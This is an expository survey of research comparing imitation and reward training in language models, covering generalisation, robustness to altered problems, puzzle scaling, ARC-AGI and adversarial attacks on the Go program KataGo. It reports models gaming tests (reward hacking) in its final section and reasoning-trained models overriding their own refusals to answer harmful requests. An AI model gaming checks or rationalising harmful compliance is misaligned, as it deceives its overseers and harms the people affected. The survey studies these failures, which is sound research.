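The slogan that imitation memorises while reward training generalises comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training prompt, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, answering with compass directions such as "north" in training and with words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

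Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some imitation training, and used the same amount of computing. The table gives out-of-distribution scores in per cent:

| Task and change | Starting model | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
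| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, other cities after New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reward training improved every score and imitation lowered every one. But the gains on the card game with new values were small, and they depended on letting the model try a problem several times during reward training, with a message from the verifier after each try. The score on text cards with new values rose by 5.99 points with up to ten tries per problem, but by only 0.48 with a single try.

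Reward training also needed imitation to get started. When Chu and colleagues left out the first round of imitation, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the verifier could not extract an answer. But if the model had already had too much imitation training, reward training could not restore its performance under the new rule.

### Fixed prompts as a shortcut

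After imitation training, the text navigator got 1.3% of its steps right, which is worse than choosing at random among a few permitted moves. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes scores like this to the training prompts. Every training example states the rule in the same sentence, so a model that ignores that sentence makes no extra errors and receives no correction.

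Lin and colleagues tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. On Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the test, the prompt told them to answer 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead, and both scored zero. When the researchers kept the new prompt but had the scorer accept the old words, Qwen's score rose to 93% and Llama's to 90%, close to their scores on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were using the old words as a shortcut. On the card game, however, Qwen scored only 1% when the scorer kept the old values, so it was not simply applying the old rule there.

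To break the shortcut, Lin and colleagues varied the rule from one training example to the next, for instance by using four random words for the moves and stating in the prompt what each one meant. They also tried replacing the bare answers in the demonstrations with worked solutions. The table gives Qwen's scores in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, original | Cards, face cards count 5 | Cards, face cards count 11–13 | Five cards |
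|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Worked solutions | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Worked solutions, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reward training | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failure on numbered moves. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but on Chu's own card test, where face cards count 11 to 13, the prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7%. In training, face cards are worth 10 and no number above 10 occurs, so the test checks both whether the model reads the rule and whether it can calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Worked solutions helped with the unfamiliar numbers.

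Imitating worked solutions beat reward training in every column of the table, even without varied prompts, but reward training did better in some other tests. When the moves had arbitrary symbols as names, reward training led by 55% to 22% until the imitation data included varied prompts. With Llama, reward training kept its lead on five cards, by 37% to 23%. Llama's reward training on Sokoban reached only 43% on the original puzzles, so it is a weak baseline for judging imitation there.

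### Longer training and better demonstrations

Puzzles with a changed rule are a narrow test of transfer. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. The gains from reward training carried over, while imitation often lowered scores on tasks that did not involve reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same for imitation when they trained the base model of Qwen3-14B for one pass over about 20,000 mathematics solutions. Its mathematics scores rose substantially, but its programming and science scores hardly changed, and it became worse at following instructions.

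Ren and colleagues then extended training to eight passes through the same data. Scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and ended above those of the untrained model. Early in training the model wrote very long answers full of unproductive attempts, and later its answers became shorter and more accurate. An experimenter who stopped after one pass would see only the lower scores and long answers. Ren and colleagues infer that models copy the length of the demonstrations before they learn to use the reasoning in them.

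The result also depended on what the model imitated. These are Qwen3-14B's final scores, in per cent, on contest mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and following instructions:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
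| Short human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which were of mixed quality and often skipped steps, made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Training on the arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised scores in science and programming, even though the game teaches almost nothing about either. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits that the game's solutions repeatedly demonstrate, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails.

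The size of the base model also mattered. With the same data and schedule, Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters gained less than the one with 14 billion. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, improved little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. Researchers who test only a small model could therefore conclude that imitation does not transfer, even when it would in a larger one.

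After training on long reasoning, the models also complied with harmful requests far more often. They would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then answer. Detectors for this pattern flagged 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles.

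Ren and colleagues also ran reward training on the same model and problems, with the same number of weight updates. Imitation did better on all five tests of reasoning, and results on the other tests were mixed. They do not claim a general advantage for imitation, because the two methods used different amounts of computing and reward training is sensitive to how engineers set it up.

### Matching the number of answers

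In most comparisons, a model in reward training has more material to learn from. It might write eight answers to each problem, while a model in imitation training sees one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other areas, such as science, planning and everyday physics. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

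With one correct answer per problem, imitation scored lower than reward training. Training on answers from the reward-trained version of the same model gave an average of 38.7%, while training on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, gave only 34.9%. A blend with 70% of its answers from the reward-trained model averaged 40.1%, higher than either source alone.

Hou and colleagues then trained a model to imitate about 138,000 answers from the reward-trained model, as many as reward training had used. Of these, 39,623 were correct and 98,641 were wrong. The model averaged 43.7%, practically the same as with reward training. Imitating only the correct answers had already come close. Training on those three times, which took nearly as much computing as the full set, still gave a worse result than the full set. Part of the advantage that earlier papers credited to reward training therefore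 came from a larger number of different answers.

Imitation training on a mixture of answers, 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, reached 44.4%, and Hou and colleagues conclude that imitation can generalise better than reward training. The evidence for this is weak, and the results are also consistent with the two methods generalising equally well. The lead over reward training is 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the same mixture scored 41.3%, below the 42.5% of reward training, and the best mixture, half from each model, scored 42.6%.

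The averages probably also depend partly on whether a model states its answer in a form the scoring program can find, not only on reasoning. In MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, most questions offer ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The untrained model got 9.2%, the reward-trained model 45.7%, and the model that imitated single answers from Qwen3-14B 1.1%. Lack of knowledge alone would not push a score that far below guessing, so the imitation model most likely did not give its answers in a form the program could find. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for almost a third of the ten-point gain in the average from reward training. Learning to finish an answer properly is useful, but it is less impressive transfer than learning to reason about a new subject.

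### Imitating wrong answers instead of penalising them

Hou and colleagues added 98,641 wrong answers to the data for imitation training, which taught the model to make every token of those answers more likely. Reward training would have made them less likely. If penalising wrong answers were what produced the transfer to other subjects, training the model to imitate them should have destroyed that transfer. But the average score rose slightly, and performance in mathematics held up too.

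Hou and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that an answer with a wrong ending can still contain many correct steps. This matches the observation that a penalty on a whole answer also falls on its good parts. If the model mostly learns how to approach a problem, it may matter little whether training makes the last line more or less likely.

This is compatible with Zhu's finding that penalties alone can improve a model. Zhu and colleagues measured success in mathematics, over one attempt and over many, whereas Hou measured single attempts in other subjects. The imitated answers also came from a model already trained with rewards and penalties, so penalties may have contributed before the copying began. The result still shows that a model can achieve this much transfer by copying another model's answers, including the mistakes in them, without being penalised for its own.

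### Rare methods

To find out why more answers help, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in each solution. It identified 138, from symmetry to proof by contradiction, many of them rare. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used them more often in other subjects. When the researchers removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40. This shows that training affects which methods a model tries. It is weaker evidence about overall accuracy, since a model that solves a question by a rare method might otherwise have solved it by a common one.

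They also analyse mathematically a simplified network with one attention layer and a single training step. Each question has K right answers, one for each method. Imitation training strengthens each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Reward training gives every right answer the same reward, so the network learns all K equally. On new questions that only one method can solve, the reward-trained network always succeeds. The imitation-trained network succeeds if that method produced at least 1/log K of the training answers, but is right at most half the time if the method produced 1/K or less.

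The account is too favourable to reward training. Its theorem uses the average reward over every possible answer, while a real model learns from a handful of samples. As the earlier three-token example showed, rewarding a small sample makes the correct answers outside it less likely. The theorem therefore cannot show that reward training preserves rare methods in practice.

### New abilities and more reliable old ones

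All of these comparisons score a single answer or an average over single answers, so they cannot show whether a model has gained a new ability or uses an old one more reliably. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish the two with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Reward-trained models beat their base models in mathematics and programming on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without extending the set of problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model did extend that set in their tests, since the stronger model supplied solutions that the model being trained would not have written.

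Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. In AIME, the American school contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, reward training did extend what the base model could do, so much of the disagreement is about the metric. But the stricter measure needs a judge, usually another language model, which can make mistakes. Luck is also a poor explanation for the results in programming, where a random program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests.

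Hou and colleagues cite further results on both sides. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that much longer reward training produced strategies the base model did not reach. Yiyou Sun and colleagues found that reward-trained models could solve tasks that required recombining skills they had learned, but remained weak on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

Making old skills more reliable can amount to a new ability when a task chains many of them together, so the distinction between the two is not sharp. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually solve every problem. But suppose a problem takes eight steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 15,000 attempts. If reward training raises the figure for each step to 90%, the model will succeed 43% of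 the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would probably fail if given only a few hundred attempts, while the trained model would usually need only two or three.

### Combining skills

Experiments on combining skills test this directly, because the experimenters control which skills the model has and which combinations it has seen. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran such an experiment using functions that change strings of letters. If one function writes a string twice and another reverses it, applying both to "ab" gives "baba". The functions had meaningless names, and the model first learned what each one did separately. Reward training on pairs of functions then taught it to handle unseen pairs and longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. Imitation training on the same data produced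 none of these results.

*Composition-RL*, by Xin Xu and colleagues (2026), joins existing problems into harder ones that a verifier can still check. The method changes which problems the model trains on, so it is relevant to choosing training problems but not to whether rewards work better than imitation.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether practice on single skills is enough. They used operations on data structures, the ways programs arrange information. A single-skill question might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Counting from 0, the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined question might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The verifier checked only the final result.

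One copy of Qwen3-4B received reward training on single operations, and another received the same number of training steps on sequences of operations. The first copy got better at single operations but improved little on sequences, while the second got better at both. The difference was clearer for sequences that switched between inserting and deleting than for sequences that repeated one operation. Models from two other families showed the same pattern.

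The difference was clearest for segment trees, which store a summary of a whole list, of each half, of each quarter and so on. To build one, a model must process parts of the list separately and then combine the results. All the models performed single operations almost perfectly. On whole trees, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew longer. The model trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

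### Why single skills do not add up

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound like the one for a learner that drifts off the road. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-skill questions. The probability that it fails a combined question is at most

C × ε

The factor C is how often a situation arises in combined questions divided by how often it arises in single-skill training, for the situation where this ratio is highest. If a combined question has 20 steps and situations arise in the same proportions as in single-skill training, C is 20, so an error rate of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 20%. But if half of the 20 steps involve a list that earlier operations have made untidy, and such lists make up only 1% of single-skill training, C is at least 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. At the same error rate, the bound is then above 100% and guarantees nothing.

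When a model is trained on sequences and tested on single skills, errors cannot build up during the test, because each question has only one step. If a mistake in the first step of a sequence ruins the final result, a model that usually gets sequences right must usually get the first step right, and that step is a single-skill question. Practice on sequences therefore also teaches the single skills, as long as the single-skill test contains situations that can occur at the start of a sequence.

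The two-hop experiments left open whether reward training helps models combine what they know when they can write out their steps. It does when the training itself includes combinations, but it helped only modestly on tasks that also needed an unfamiliar skill, such as sorting points in several dimensions or extracting the data from a story. In a small trial with software tools, reward training on requests that needed one function call did not prepare a model well for requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several did prepare it for requests that needed one.

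### Conflicts that remain

He and colleagues also compared reward training with imitation on mixed sequences. The tasks are algorithmic, so a program could write out every step of a correct solution for the model to copy. The imitator did well on inputs of the length it had trained on, but as inputs grew longer, its accuracy fell much faster than the reward-trained model's. Lin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. With Qwen, their imitators, which also learned from worked solutions, did better than reward-trained models on larger puzzles and five-card hands.

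The amount of data is an unlikely explanation, because a program can generate as many solutions as needed. The style of the solutions is a more likely one. The solutions in Lin were written by a language model, Qwen3-8B, after reward training on the same task, whereas those in He followed a fixed template. A student model may easily copy a template for short inputs without learning how to continue it for long ones. Hou's comparison of sources supports this explanation, because answers from a close relative of the student helped more than answers from a stronger model. A direct test would be to train He's imitation models on solutions written by He's reward-trained model, but nobody has done this yet.

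Results on repetition also conflict. With the number of weight updates held equal, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 solutions than from one pass through 20,000, scoring 59.9% against 46.8% on science. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set was worse than using more answers once. Ren's solutions were long and came from a much larger model, so one pass may not have been enough to learn them. Most of Hou's best data resembled the student model's own output. These differences could explain the conflict, but neither group varied the source of the data and the number of passes together.

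In each case where imitation kept up with reward training, the text it copied came from a model that had already had reward training. Lin's worked solutions and Hou's best data came from such models, as did Ren's demonstrations, which came from Qwen3-32B and, in a repeat of the experiment, from DeepSeek-R1. Imitation fell behind in the experiments by Chu and He, where the demonstrations were bare answers or filled-in templates. These results suggest that a student model does not need rewards of its own to generalise well, but they leave open whether anyone could have produced such good demonstrations without using rewards at an earlier stage.

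## Reliability on altered inputs, against opponents and under flawed rewards

A model's reliance on a shortcut can stay hidden until the problem changes, as it did with the old move names in Lin's Sokoban puzzles. Researchers therefore take problems that a model can solve, change surface details without changing the method of solution, and check whether the score falls.

### How altered-problem tests work

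*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. It uses 677 pairs, each made up of a school math word problem from the GSM8K dataset and an altered copy. About half the copies rename the characters, and the rest write the numbers differently, for example "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The researchers discarded any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. They count a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the copy.

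Some flips happen by chance. If a model errs at random on 5% of problems, altered or not, it will solve the original and fail the altered copy in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of pairs. It will do the reverse equally often, so the alteration lowers accuracy only if flips from right to wrong outnumber flips from wrong to right.

Even a real drop has several possible causes. The copy may be longer or less clear, its numbers may be harder to calculate with, or the answer may hit a length limit. The original may also have been in the training data, in which case the original score is too high and the score on the copies is more accurate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) separates some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. One set of copies rewords the problem but keeps every quantity, another changes the layout but keeps every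 word, and another adds measured amounts of padding. If neutral padding lowers the score as much as a distracting sentence of the same length, length is the likely cause.

### School mathematics with new names, numbers and clauses

The best-known test comes from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote harder versions with one or two more conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

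| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The effect of changing the names and numbers in problems is weak evidence for this. It was small in the strongest models of the time, and a score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that a test must also allow for the uncertainty in the original scores, and that the drops are then not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper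 that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions. They also suspect that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and answering those would be a case of lookup.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. One problem lists the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The right answer is $291, but o1-preview, the first reasoning model OpenAI released, took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, training would not have corrected the shortcut of using every number, because it always gave the right answer.

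Some of the drop probably comes from ambiguous wording. Another problem asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". o1-preview left out the donated items, which is wrong according to the answer key, but a person could also read the condition that way. Ambiguity can't explain the mistake about inflation.

Newer models handle new names and numbers well. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic and their originals. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. Writing and running Python code instead did not make it more robust. The study used only grade-school problems, and its result is only weak evidence about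 how models handle irrelevant clauses.

Trick questions come closer to testing those. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 73% of questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, while the older GPT-4o mini correctly answered none. But on questions with negations and exceptions, GPT-4o mini had the highest score, 73%, and GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode had the lowest, 47%. The percentages are consistent with fifteen answers per model for each kind of trap, so the gap between these two scores would be four answers. That is too small to show that newer models are worse at negation, but it suggests that progress has been uneven.

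Accuracy drops more when the alteration changes more than surface details. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on multi-turn scientific tasks and altered the evidence, reasoning or conclusions along the way. Changes to the data and statistical evidence lowered accuracy by 34 to 53 points but progress through the task by less than 4 points, so the models kept working through the stages while their answers went wrong. Models with higher accuracy on the unaltered tasks were not always more robust. Such changes can make a task harder for anyone, so these drops are not evidence of shortcuts in the way that a drop after a change of names would be.

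### Traces of next-word prediction

Researchers can also choose alterations by considering what training would make easy. Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to common text. Thomas McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Several models of the time behaved as predicted.

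McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which was also trained with rewards. In one test, the model decodes a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding is mechanical, and an unlikely sentence takes no more steps than a likely one of the same length. Yet o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of very likely sentences and 47% of very unlikely ones.

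The same group compared common tasks with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did much worse on some of the rare variants. o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% and 99.9% on acronyms, but it wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. A gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted it more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

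Reward training apparently weakened the effect of pretraining without removing it. A model that is unsure of a letter may fill in whatever makes a likely word. This works well for reading a smudged note but badly for decoding a cipher. The model seems to combine a partly reliable procedure with expectations about the result, so this is neither lookup nor a pure algorithm. o1-preview is now two years old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

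### Puzzles that take more and more moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, is the source of the "accuracy collapse" mentioned at the start of this report. Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad at about the time it was published. The study used four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In the other two puzzles, the player swaps rows of checkers or restacks blocks.

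A program checked every move, and each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, which require only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

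Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments:

- With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so models had lost marks for failing at the impossible.
- A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit into the permitted output, and models sometimes state that they are cutting the list short.
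- Several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The Apple team dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Their main result still holds, because the collapse happens well below those sizes. Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move implies that the output limit allows twelve or thirteen disks. The programs show that the models know the algorithm, which is well known and probably in their training data, but not that they can carry it out.

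Carrying it out is hard partly because errors build up. If each move is right with probability p, a solution of L moves is right with probability p^L. At p = 0.995, a model would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse.

A steady error rate per move does not fit all of the Apple results, however. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5%. At that rate, only 46% of five-disk solutions would be free of errors, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles. The models must have become less reliable per move as the puzzles grew.

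*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason. The researchers gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so that only execution remained, and found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context already contains its own mistakes. The kart program trained without examples from the edge of the road had a similar problem. Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but thinking before each answer reduced it. The researchers also point out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

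*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so output length was no longer a problem. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards and often moved back and forth without making progress.

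The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, without separating any actor from their agent. With a boat for three there is no such routine, so the model has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and failing a short puzzle while solving a long one is not evidence that a model has memorised the long one.

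Engineers can also work around the slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that made over a million Hanoi moves, enough for twenty disks, without a mistake. The system requested one move at a time, discarded answers with warning signs, and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative, a required lead of four votes lets the wrong answer win about once in 100 million moves. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 1%. The system achieves this reliability through the way it queries the model and selects answers, without further training.

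Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found similar collapses, with accuracy often falling by more than half beyond some puzzle size. They argue that a true algorithm would degrade gradually and that a sudden collapse points to heuristics. But the formula p^L in their own paper undermines this argument, because it implies that even a model that follows the right algorithm with rare slips will collapse suddenly. The models also predate GPT-5.5, so the study does not test Bubeck's claim that the problem has since disappeared.

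### Unfamiliar games

The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a long time. The ARC-AGI tests from the ARC Prize Foundation instead test whether it can work out an unknown rule from very little evidence. In the first two versions, the model sees a few examples of a rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. By May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 53% on it but only 3% on the second version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats anything below 5% as noise, so a skill that looked general on one set of puzzles had barely carried over to a harder set of the same type.

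The third version replaces the grids with small interactive games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes them as "never-before-seen" environments that require exploration, planning and memory. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline, and counts actions spent learning how the game works. A model that scores 60% may therefore have solved more than 60% of the levels, but inefficiently.

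Progress on this test was very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper gives the March figure as the best score at the test's release. The other scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's reports on the two later models. The two September scores are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model can see of its earlier moves. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

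A high score on hidden games can't come from looking up stored answers. It is also unlikely to come from a simple shortcut, because the player has to reach the goal, not just produce a plausible answer. Scepticism based on March's near-zero scores is out of date.

The score could still come from similarity to training games or from substituting familiar parts. Developers could build thousands of games in the same style and train models on them with rewards, which would make many of the hidden games similar to the training data. Outsiders don't know how much of this OpenAI or Anthropic did. If they did a lot, the result shows strong transfer within a family of games, which is still more than the models could do in the spring.

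The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn from a failed move only through the record of the game in its context. If it loses track of its failed moves, it may repeat them, which may be why the harness matters so much.

### Go programs and encircling groups

Researchers who test a network on altered problems choose a few changes in advance, but an opponent can search for whatever change does the most damage. The clearest case is Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

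KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human in normal play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker learned to let KataGo encircle a small group of its stones. The encircling stones form a ring, which the attacker gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

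Self-play is on-policy training with a clear error signal, because every game ends in a win or a loss. But the signal only covers positions the players reach. If neither copy of KataGo plays to surround a ring, neither loses a game by misjudging one, and the mistake goes uncorrected through millions of games. Self-play has no expert like the one in DAgger, who could have pointed out the mistake.

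The failure also doesn't look like lookup or crude similarity. The network may judge groups by passing information from stone to stone, a sensible method that breaks down when the chain closes into a loop, and a general method with a gap like this can lose as badly as a memorised one.

KataGo's developers trained it on the losing positions. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more variants. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new attackers against the updated networks. One attacker beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, and did not use a ring.

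The repair therefore fixed only a narrow weakness. The new attack works less well than the ring when KataGo searches more deeply, which is some progress, but a human expert can copy it too. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, as well as a different network architecture, but new attackers beat these versions too. Correcting a loss teaches the program about that loss and whatever it treats as similar, but an opponent can still look for other weaknesses.

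A network can therefore perform well on average and still fail in the worst case. Training made KataGo stronger than any human against ordinary opponents, and a test on typical games would not have revealed the weakness.

### Training on a flawed reward

In Go, the reward is exactly what the developers want, which is for the model to win. In most other tasks, the reward is a proxy for the goal. For example, a developer who wants correct programs might reward programs that pass a set of tests. Training then improves the test results, but it makes the programs more correct only to the extent that better test results reflect correctness. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

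Suppose a model writes programs honestly 99% of the time, and 40% of these are correct and pass the tests. The other 1% are written to satisfy the tests without doing the job, and always pass. In a simple form of reward training, each round makes the model's new programs resemble the ones that passed. The odds of cheating are then multiplied by 1/0.4 = 2.5 every round:

| Rounds of training | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass | Programs that are correct |
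|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 0.4% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement. In practice, honest programs would also get better during training, which would slow the takeover, and developers inspect samples and repair the tests. But nothing in the error signal itself favours the honest programs. The model can learn to exploit a loophole, whereas the verifiers that reject right answers by accident mostly waste information.

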